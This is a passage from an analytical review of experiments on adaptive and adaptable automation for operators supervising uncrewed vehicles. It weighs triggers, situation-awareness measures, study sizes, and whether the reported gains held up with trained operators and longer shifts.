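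Advocates can also argue that adaptable automation is less stressful. Johnson summarises studies from 2012 and 2013 in which Sauer and colleagues compared it with adaptive automation. Under high stress, people with adaptable automation used more active strategies and were more self-confident. Automation triggered by performance sometimes increased felt workload, fatigue and anxiety compared with adaptable automation. Johnson suggests that operators may worry about software taking over when they falter. If so, operators would see the handover itself as a sign that they are doing badly.

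This is a good reason to avoid performance triggers, but a weaker reason to let the operator decide, because event triggers also did better than performance triggers on these ratings and don't depend on how well the operator is performing. In a low-stress setting, Sauer and colleagues found no clear benefit of any mode for the main task. The ALOA participants who preferred a performance trigger in 2011 were comparing it with automation at a constant level, so their preference doesn't conflict with Sauer's results.

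The weakest claim is that operators choose a suitable level of automation. In *Calibrating adaptable automation to individuals* (2019), participants watched and listened for targets, and either chose among four levels or worked at one set for them. Those with poorer control over their attention preferred more automation, which might be sensible. But participants performed better when the researchers had assigned the level in advance.

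A related choice is how much of its reasoning the software shows. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested this with decision aids for controlling uncrewed vehicles. More information helped people judge when to rely on the automation, but letting them choose the amount did not improve accuracy over a fixed setting.

Neither result rules out adaptable automation, but both suggest giving operators a good starting level that they can change, rather than expecting them to find one during a mission. A researcher has to tune that level for the people and the task, which brings back some of the work that adaptable automation seemed to avoid.

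### Too busy to ask

The strongest argument against adaptable automation is that overloaded operators may not ask for help. Asking takes attention, and operators may not realise they need help, since they can't delegate a problem with an aircraft they have overlooked. In the MIT experiment, vehicles waited far longer for operators to notice them than for operators who were busy with other vehicles.

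RoboFlag gives this objection some support, since flexible control stopped helping when the number of robots doubled. Christensen and Estepp's 2013 experiment is more directly relevant. People did better with a physiological trigger than with a switch they controlled, but only on the last of three days. That is weak evidence for the trigger, but it doesn't show that people can do without one.

How serious the problem is depends on how often operators forget to ask for help and how long they leave the automation on. Suppose an operator is overloaded for one 1.8-minute spell each hour, or 3 percent of the time. In six hours out of ten, the operator asks for help a third of the way through the spell, and in the other four does not ask. The automation then covers 0.6 × 2/3 = 40 percent of the overload. Wilson and Russell's networks would cover 80 percent but would also give about 5.8 minutes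 of unneeded help an hour.

If the operator switches the automation off promptly, asking for it gives half as much useful help as the network trigger, with almost no unneeded help. If the operator forgets to switch it off for ten minutes after each spell, unneeded help averages 0.6 × 10 = 6 minutes an hour, about the same as with the network trigger, which still gives twice as much useful help. An adaptable system should therefore make it easy to hand a task back as well as to call for help, for example by ending a play when its task is complete.

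Operators can also ask for automation in advance. Johnson suggests letting them help define the triggers. For example, an operator could tell the software before a mission to take over routing whenever three vehicles are waiting. The operator still makes the decision, but doesn't have to make it at the busiest moment. Like any event trigger, this helps only in situations the operator foresees.

### When the software proposes and the operator accepts

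Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommended two compromises for early systems. In one, the software detects the overload and offers to take over, and the operator accepts or refuses. Johnson phrases the offer as "I can step in now, shall I?" Operators don't have to notice their own overload, and the level of automation never changes without their knowledge.

It is difficult to decide what the system should do when the operator does not answer an offer of automation. If it does nothing, operators who are too busy to answer get no help, even though the system is meant for them. If the automation starts anyway, they may not notice. The right default probably depends on the task. Software that groups low-priority messages can start without an answer, because little goes wrong if the operator misses the change. But if software reroutes a vehicle while the operator is planning its route by hand,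 the two may work against each other.

Too many offers would also add to the load. If the 5.8 minutes of unneeded help an hour from Wilson and Russell's networks came in five-second bursts, the software would make about 70 pointless offers an hour. Operators would soon learn to dismiss all offers, including the useful ones. A system that offers help therefore needs a stricter trigger than one that helps without asking, even if it misses some overloads.

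*Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* describes an experiment in which Cummings and colleagues had operators supervise a network of uncrewed vehicles while software proposed new plans at one of three rates. Rapid replanning could cause high workload and ultimately worsen the performance of the whole system. The planner found routes and allocated vehicles faster than a person could, but the operator still had to keep up with its proposals.

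Operators and software can also share a single task. The Air Force Research Laboratory tried this for switching between the cameras of two distant aircraft, which can leave an operator disoriented. Ruff and Calhoun describe three versions:

- The view switched at once to the other aircraft's camera.
- Software animated a flight up from one camera to a simulated view from about 12,000 feet above the other aircraft, paused there for two seconds, and then took five seconds to descend to its camera.
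- Software made the same flight up, but the operator could look around from the high viewpoint and pressed a button to descend.

The animated transitions helped operators decide where to move the camera next. Ruff and Calhoun conclude that the operator should control the high-altitude part, but they note that a longer pause in the fully automatic version might have worked as well. The benefit may therefore have come from having more time to look rather than from being in control.

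de Visser, Kidwell and colleagues, in *Best of Both Worlds* (2013), describe a system for operators of uncrewed aircraft that combines adaptive automation with delegation, the Adaptive Interface Management System. For a fair test, researchers would have to compare it with each of its two parts alone, using the same tasks and the same aids. The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory has since built a tool that could support such tests. With *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery* (2024), a set of computer tasks that people do at the same time, researchers can let participants hand over a task voluntarily, alert them to turn the automation on, or force the handover. It can also vary how reliable the automation is.

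### Plays from IMPACT to the swarm

The Air Force extended play-calling to a larger control station, the Intelligent Multi-UxV Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies, or IMPACT ("UxV" covers uncrewed vehicles of any kind). Operators could call a play to say what the vehicles should achieve and leave the planning to software. Behymer, Rothwell and colleagues, including Ruff, Calhoun and Draper, who had worked on the earlier delegation research, published an initial evaluation in 2017.

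In DARPA's later swarm exercises, commanders used plays to complete missions with 100 vehicles each, compared with eight robots in RoboFlag. This suggests that the number of vehicles matters less than the number of decisions, since one play can occupy dozens of vehicles. A RoboFlag player who could group eight robots freely may have had more to decide than a commander who directed 100 vehicles with a short list of plays. But the exercises did not compare plays with an automatic trigger. Commanders were still briefly overloaded at times, so software that adapted to their workload might have helped.

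Designers are now also considering how to divide each decision between person and machine. *Designing by Degree* asked experts to judge three ways of doing this, using an uncrewed naval surface vessel as the example. In one, the operator delegated individual tasks throughout, and in another, whole goals. The experts preferred the third, which used different levels of automation at different stages of a decision, because it best matched operational, regulatory and technological conditions.

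In the ALOA experiments, the mixed levels that slowed operators were across two tasks rather than across the stages of one decision. The experts judged a design without operating it under time pressure, so their preference does not show whether a busy operator could keep track of it.

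## Whether the gains held up with other operators, measures and equipment

Later experiments confirmed only part of the 2009 Army result. Automation usually helped a busy operator, but adaptive automation did better than static automation on some measures and worse on others, sometimes in the same experiment. Most participants were students, every test used a simulator, and several tests had only one vehicle. Researchers have also measured situation awareness with methods that may give different results.

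### Four ways to score situation awareness

Nobody can observe situation awareness directly, so researchers score something that ought to go with it:

- Questions during the mission: the operator answers by radio or chat while the displays stay on, as in the Army's 2009 experiment. A right answer shows that the operator knew the fact or found it in time.
- Questions with the display frozen: the experimenter stops the simulation, blanks the screens and asks what was on them, what it meant and what would happen next. The best-known version is Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. It tests what the operator remembers, and it interrupts the mission.
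- Change detection: the operator reports when something on the map moves, appears or disappears. This tests noticing, but not understanding or foresight.
- Self-rating: the operator rates their own awareness afterwards, which partly measures confidence.

An operator who remembers little but knows where to look would do well on questions asked during the mission and badly on questions asked with the screens blank. Someone who has overlooked a new missile battery would do badly on both, but might still rate themselves highly, because people can't report what they never noticed. For a supervisor who always has the displays, finding a fact quickly may matter more than remembering it. But operators with more spare time also do better on questions asked during the mission, which may have inflated the gains in 2009.

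*Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), reports that participants in the Air Force's 2011 experiment rated their awareness higher with adaptive automation than with static automation. In the 2012 experiment, the difference was not significant. The 2011 participants also preferred the adaptive scheme, so their awareness ratings may partly reflect that preference.

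O'Hara and Higgins complain that many experimenters did not specify what their questions about awareness covered. Operators can be aware of the mission, of what the automation is doing, or of both. Someone may know where every enemy unit is and still wrongly believe that the software is identifying targets. A question about the map would not reveal this mode confusion, so an experimenter would have to ask who is doing which task at that moment.

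### How many questions a test needs

Participants in the 2009 Army experiment answered two yes-or-no questions in the second half of each mission, or eight in each condition. Each answer therefore counted for 12.5 points of a participant's score. Participants scored an average of 7.4 points higher with adaptive automation than with static automation, a difference of about 0.6 of a question per person.

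If a participant has a 60 percent chance of getting each question right, luck alone gives a score based on eight questions a standard deviation of

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 8) ≈ 0.17

or 17 points. For the difference between two averages of 16 people, the corresponding figure is about 6 points. A lead of 7.4 points is therefore not much larger than chance would often produce.

An experiment with the same 16 people would need about 43 questions per condition to detect a lead of that size reliably. That is about 11 per half-mission, or one every 14 seconds, which would in effect give the operators a fifth task. Longer missions are a better solution, and the next experiments at the University of Central Florida used them.

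### One ground robot, with the driving handed over

Keryl Cosenzo, who had worked on the 2009 experiment, then tested adaptive automation of a different task, driving a ground robot, in *Adaptive Automation Effects On Operator Performance During A Reconnaissance Mission* (Cosenzo, Chen and colleagues, 2010). Students used the robot to look for hostile targets while following the mission on a map. They drove it by remote control throughout in the manual condition, and it was semi-autonomous throughout in the static condition. In the adaptive condition, its autonomy changed with the task load, meaning the number of targets on the display.

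| Measure | When load rose | When load fell |
|---|---|---|
| Threats detected | Fell less with manual and adaptive control than with static | Best with adaptive |
| Awareness questions | Better with either kind of automation than with manual control | No difference |
| Map changes noticed | No difference | No difference |

Workload ratings did not differ between conditions, perhaps because even the low load was demanding.

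This experiment tested the effect of giving the task back to operators, which the 2009 experiment had not. When the load fell and the operators with adaptive automation took back more of the driving, they detected more threats than the other two groups. Operators in the manual condition were also driving at that point and did worse, so driving alone doesn't explain the result. The adaptive group could have benefited from a rest from driving during the busy period, or the change itself could have regained their attention, as Ruff and colleagues later suspected.

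The result for rising load is harder to interpret. An operator who starts with a higher score can lose more points, so a smaller drop doesn't necessarily mean better performance at high load.

Automating the driving did not help people notice map changes, although in 2009 automating target identification had nearly doubled the number noticed. Driving mainly occupies the hands, while searching for targets competes with the map for visual attention.

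*The Utility Of Adaptive Automation In Intelligence, Surveillance, And Reconnaissance Operations* (Reinerman-Jones, Sprouse and colleagues, 2011) describes a longer version of the task, with 24-minute missions and radio messages that participants answered aloud. Participants drove the vehicle with a joystick or watched it follow waypoints. In the adaptive missions, control switched between the two depending on the load from the map task. O'Hara and Higgins summarise a closely related 2011 experiment on students by largely the same group. In that experiment, more automation helped at every load, but the switching in adaptive automation hurt performance when load was high. This fits the objection Billings and Woods made in 1994.

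### When the help arrives three minutes late

The same university then ran the most detailed of these experiments, which Grant Taylor and colleagues report in *What to Automate*. Each of the 60 undergraduates supervised one ground vehicle in a simulated town for four 24-minute missions. They drove along a set route, clicked on enemy soldiers and armed civilians in the video, and reported when icons appeared, disappeared or moved on a map. A mission had about 48 threats and 168 map changes, compared with eight map changes in each 2009 mission, so luck affects the scores much less.

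One group of participants had software that played a sound whenever the map changed, without revealing what had changed. The other group had software that drove the vehicle. In static missions, the aid was on throughout. In adaptive missions, it followed the load with a three-minute delay, as the experimenters switched the load between 4 and 10 map changes a minute. The delay represented the time a real system would need to detect a change in the operator, and the researchers deliberately set it too long. They also wanted to avoid switching the aid in response to a brief peak in load.

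| Minutes | 0–3 | 3–6 | 6–9 | 9–12 | 12–15 | 15–18 | 18–21 | 21–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load | low | high | high | low | low | high | high | low |
| Adaptive aid | off | off | on | on | off | off | on | on |

The aid was on for six of the twelve busy minutes and six of the twelve quiet ones. The same was true of the missions that started with high load. The adaptive condition therefore amounted to having the aid half the time, regardless of how busy the operator was.

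| Average score | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Map changes identified, group with the sound | 59.7% | 50.3% |
| Map changes identified, group with automatic driving | 43.3% | 40.8% |
| Threats detected, both groups | 71.3% | 75.3% |

Static automation was better for the map, especially with the sound. Participants who had the sound identified 64 percent of changes with it on and 44 percent with it off, so losing it for half the mission should lower their score by about 10 points. The drop in the adaptive condition was 9.4 points. Adaptive automation was better for threats by 4 points, or about two threats per mission. Without the aid, participants may have shifted their attention from the map back to the video.

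The result says little about well-timed adaptive automation, but it does show what a slow trigger costs. If an overload lasts longer than the delay, the share of it that the help covers is

1 − (delay ÷ length of the overload)

Help that arrives three minutes into a six-minute overload covers half of it. With a ten-second delay, it would cover 97 percent. A three-minute delay would miss a two-minute overload completely. The Army's 2009 trigger needed about 2.5 minutes to collect its four map changes, so a three-minute delay is long but plausible for a trigger that scores occasional events.

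The measures of workload also gave conflicting results. The group with the sound did better on the map than the group with automatic driving, but rated both effort and time pressure higher. Participants thought they performed better in adaptive missions, which was true for threats but not for the map. Their ratings of effort did not differ between static and adaptive missions, but the variation in the interval between their heartbeats did. This interval varies less when a person is working harder, and by that measure adaptive switching reduced workload for the group with the sound and raised it for the group with automatic driving.

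Taylor and colleagues conclude that automation has to relieve the kind of work that is overloading the operator. In support of this, the sound helped with the map task much more than automatic driving did. But the sound also announced the events that the map task scored, so it would probably have helped even an operator with nothing else to do.

### Six aircraft and a gaze tracker

Lim, Choi and Yang (2019), in *Adaptive Ground Control System of Multiple-UAV Operators in a Simulated Environment*, tested a station from which one operator controls six aircraft. The participants were 30 volunteers at Kookmin University in Seoul, with an average age of 23. The aircraft flew their routes automatically. When an aircraft entered a mission zone, the operator looked for a target in a photograph and clicked to report it, fire, or record that there was none. Each ten-minute run contained 170 of these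 decisions, or about one every 3.5 seconds.

The adaptive station had four additions. A time bar turned red when an aircraft had five seconds or less left, and that aircraft's control panel changed colour in the same way. A display showed the remaining time, and software used the operator's gaze and each aircraft's state to suggest which aircraft to deal with next.

| Measure | Conventional station | Adaptive station |
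|---|---|---|
| Decisions completed | 95.4% | 97.3% |
| Decisions completed correctly | 88.4% | 90.4% |
| Average time per decision | 3.20 s | 2.93 s |
| Pupil diameter | 4.32 mm | 4.18 mm |

All of these differences were significant but small. Operators completed about three more of the 170 decisions. The score could hardly rise further, and Lim and colleagues acknowledge that they needed to adjust the difficulty. The smaller pupils suggest lower workload, but blinking and the time spent looking at one place did not change significantly.

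The experiment doesn't show that adapting to the operator helped, because only the priority suggestion used the operator's gaze. The colours and the clock were ordinary display improvements, always available to every operator. Participants rated the control panel's colour change the most useful addition, at 1.27 on a scale where 0 means irrelevant, and gave the priority suggestion 0.40. Testing a station with the colours and clock but without the gaze tracker would have shown what the tracker added.

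Practice may also have contributed. According to the description of the procedure, participants used the conventional station first, but according to the results section, the order was random. If everyone used the conventional station first, ten minutes of practice could account for a two-point gain. The researchers did not measure situation awareness, and the software did not take over any of the operator's tasks.

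### Military pilots with an artificial crew member

Brand and Schulte (2021), in *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews*, studied trained military helicopter pilots, who were absent from the other experiments. The pilots flew simulated missions at the Bundeswehr University Munich. One pilot flew the helicopter while the commander directed several uncrewed reconnaissance aircraft from the cockpit.

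Their software holds a mission plan broken into small tasks and works out from the pilots' gaze, speech and button presses which tasks they are doing. Each task has ratings for eight kinds of mental demand, such as visual-spatial or manual. To estimate current workload, the software adds up these ratings with penalties for conflicts, as the Army's IMPRINT model does, and it projects the total over the next few minutes. It looks for neglected tasks, upcoming workload peaks, and critical events such as a system failure.

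How much the software helps depends on what the crew can still manage. If a pilot has only overlooked a task, the software sends a message pointing it out. If the extra task would overload the pilot, the software simplifies the work, for example by offering a solution that takes one click. It takes over the task only if the crew can't handle it and the risk is high.

In one mission, the commander was busy with one aircraft's reconnaissance and forgot to send another to scout the next part of the helicopter's route. The software predicted a workload peak, had the mission planner propose the missing task, and accepted the proposal because the helicopter was about to fly that part of the route. In another mission, a pilot taking off near enemy troops had not finished the checklist that also switches on the helicopter's electronic defences, and the software completed it. Both pilots rated the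 help as appropriate.

The crews reviewed 45 such interventions with the researchers. They found 87 percent useful and 78 percent well timed, but clearly understood what kind of intervention they were getting in only 78 percent of cases. Brand and Schulte recommend making the system more transparent, for example by announcing in advance how it will share the work.

These ratings come from people who know the job, and the software's reasons for acting were more specific than a single workload score. But the researchers chose an exploratory design, in which no crew flew the same missions without the software, because pilots were scarce and the missions too complex to repeat exactly. They report that the software several times prevented the loss of the simulated helicopter, for example by lowering the landing gear at the last moment, but pilots who know that the software will catch their mistakes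 may check less carefully.

### Which tests can support the claim

Only an experiment with a static condition can show that adapting the automation adds anything to having it.

| Test | Operators | Vehicles | What adaptive automation was compared with | Result against static automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosenzo and colleagues | Students | One | No automation and static automation | Better threat detection when load fell, no difference on the map |
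| Related Florida experiment (2011) | Students | One | Static automation | Switching hurt performance at high load |
| *What to Automate* | 60 undergraduates | One | Static automation | Better for threats, worse for the map |
| Lim and colleagues | 30 volunteers | Six | A conventional station | Not tested |
| Brand and Schulte | Military helicopter pilots | Several per crew | Nothing | Not tested |

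Among the earlier tests, only single-vehicle ones compared adaptive automation with static automation. The main later exception is the 2011 experiment by de Visser and Parasuraman. O'Hara and Higgins also report that situation awareness in that experiment was better with adaptive automation than with static.

In the Florida tests and de Visser and Parasuraman's test, the automation also followed the load set by the experimenters, not any measure of the operator. Apart from the delay in *What to Automate*, the trigger was therefore nearly perfect, and one that had to infer the load would probably do worse.

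### What the reviews add

O'Hara and Higgins conclude that adaptive automation generally improves task performance, with exceptions that the research doesn't explain. Results for situation awareness were mixed. Adaptive automation is likely to reduce workload compared with manual work but increase it compared with static automation, because the operator has to keep up with the changes. O'Hara and Higgins warn that comparing adaptive automation only with manual work can't separate the effect of adapting from the effect of automating.

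One of the better tests comes from outside vehicle supervision. Li and colleagues (2013) had students move a simulated robot arm with an automation level that was fixed, changed by the operator, changed by a performance trigger, or changed by either. The combination generally gave better performance and lower workload. Participants preferred to call for changes themselves because unexpected changes by the trigger sometimes confused them.

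O'Hara and Higgins's review summarises some experiments wrongly. They report that the well-matched aid in *What to Automate* gave better performance when it was adaptive than when it was static. That was true for threats, but the static version did better on the map, the task the aid was meant to support, so the review overstates a weaker result for adaptive timing. They also undervalue one of the stronger results, Wilson and Russell's 2007 experiment, by criticising it for comparing adaptive aid only with no aid, when it also included aid at random times.

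One search for evidence that adaptive automation helps people notice automation failures found a single experiment that tested this directly, a 1996 flight simulation in which people briefly took back an engine-monitoring task. The lack of other direct tests is a serious gap in the evidence for operators of armed vehicles.

The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory reviewed more recent aviation research in *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024). The reviewers searched four databases for work from 2014 to 2023 and found 2,555 entries. Of the 133 papers left after they removed duplicates and irrelevant entries, only 13 applied adaptive automation. Most of the others were reviews, design specifications or philosophical papers that mentioned the idea.

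Vogl and colleagues found the 13 systems too different to compare directly for efficiency. They collected 40 recommendations from the papers and condensed them into ten by their own judgement. These include adjusting tasks to the operator's state, keeping manual control available, and training pilots to detect failures. The recommendations are researchers' views on how to design such systems and don't measure the gains. Every search required the word "aviation", so the searches could easily have missed experiments with ground vehicles.

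Johnson's 2025 conference paper, which gave the advice on letting operators define triggers, reaches the most favourable conclusion. She analysed studies from 2000 to 2025 in settings relevant to industry, and found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance and safety. Trust was healthier when the trigger was an event or the operator's state, and when operators could see the reason for a change and quickly override it. Performance triggers that were opaque or badly timed risked eroding trust and skill.

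The meaning of the workload result could depend on what adaptive automation was compared with. If 25 studies found workload 10 points lower than with manual work, and 10 studies found it 5 points higher than with static automation, the average would be a reduction of 5.7 points. A designer choosing between adaptive and static automation should still expect an increase in that case. The abstract does not separate the two comparisons, and it describes the performance gains as moderate without giving a figure. The analysis also includes quasi-experiments, which do not assign people to conditions at random, so some of the differences may come from who used which system. Factory and process operators rarely face an opponent who is trying to overload them, so the result applies only loosely to operators of armed vehicles.

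### Students and soldiers

O'Hara and Higgins point out that trained operators and beginners approach tasks and decisions differently. The Florida researchers deliberately widened this gap in one respect, because Taylor and colleagues accepted only participants without military experience. The simulators were also much simpler than real systems, and so were the tasks.

In Lin's *The Impact of Automation and Stress on Human Performance in UAV Operation* (2017), participants supervised several simulated aircraft at one of two fixed levels of automation. The level of automation did not change their workload, although it changed how much they relied on the software. People with more video gaming experience performed better and felt less distress. Women and men differed on some measures, but those differences were no longer significant once Lin took gaming into account. Some of the gains in other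 experiments may therefore depend on who volunteered.

Training could shrink or increase the gains from adaptive automation. Skilled operators are overloaded less often, so they have less to gain, like the operator in Russell's 2005 study who never missed a target. But real missions are more complicated than laboratory tasks, so trained crews may still reach their limits. They may also use the help better because they know what to do with the time it frees.

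Professionals may also be less willing to accept automatic changes. O'Hara and Higgins cite research in which experienced pilots preferred automation that acts only with their consent. Students who have never been responsible for an aircraft have less reason to object when software takes over. The helicopter pilots in Munich mostly welcomed the interventions, but the software was designed to intervene only when they needed help.

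### Minutes and shifts

The missions lasted 5 minutes in the 2009 Army experiment, 10 in Seoul, 15 in the Air Force simulator and 24 in Florida. The longest was 5 percent of an eight-hour shift. Reinerman-Jones and colleagues note that people get worse at watching for rare events the longer they do it, and that they decline faster when the task is more demanding.

Short missions could make adaptive automation look worse than it is, because complacency and loss of skill have little time to develop under static automation. In *What to Automate*, however, people whose vehicle drove itself showed signs of disengagement even within 24 minutes. They had a pattern of worry and heart rhythm that the researchers associate with long, monotonous watching.

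Short missions could also exaggerate the benefits of adaptive automation. Experimenters pack them with events, so operators are busy for much of each run and a trigger has many chances to be useful. On a real shift, overload may be rarer, and operators would have hours to become annoyed by unneeded help or learn to ignore it. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would need to study trained crews supervising several vehicles for whole shifts, with adaptive automation on some days and static automation on others.

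### From the simulator into service

In 2020, O'Hara and Higgins still listed operational adaptive systems as a research and development need. Four years later, Vogl and colleagues wrote that adaptive automation was a goal of many aviation research programmes, but that current systems often rely on processes the pilot selects. They planned to use their ten recommendations to design adaptive systems for experiments at the Army laboratory. The Army's Black Hawk helicopter had already flown fully autonomously in 2022, so automating flight was further along than determining when a pilot needs automation.

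The Air Force's IMPACT control station relied on plays, which do not require measuring workload. As of 2022, the Army's helicopter programme, HSA-DM, had not yet connected its measurements to the automation.

This evidence comes from research laboratories and doesn't show whether the control systems for the Army's robotic vehicles, the Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft or current drone swarms use a workload trigger. A system could have one under another name, such as a rule that groups alerts when too many are waiting. Settling the question for a particular system would require knowing whether its software automatically changes the operator's share of the work, and what signal makes it do so.
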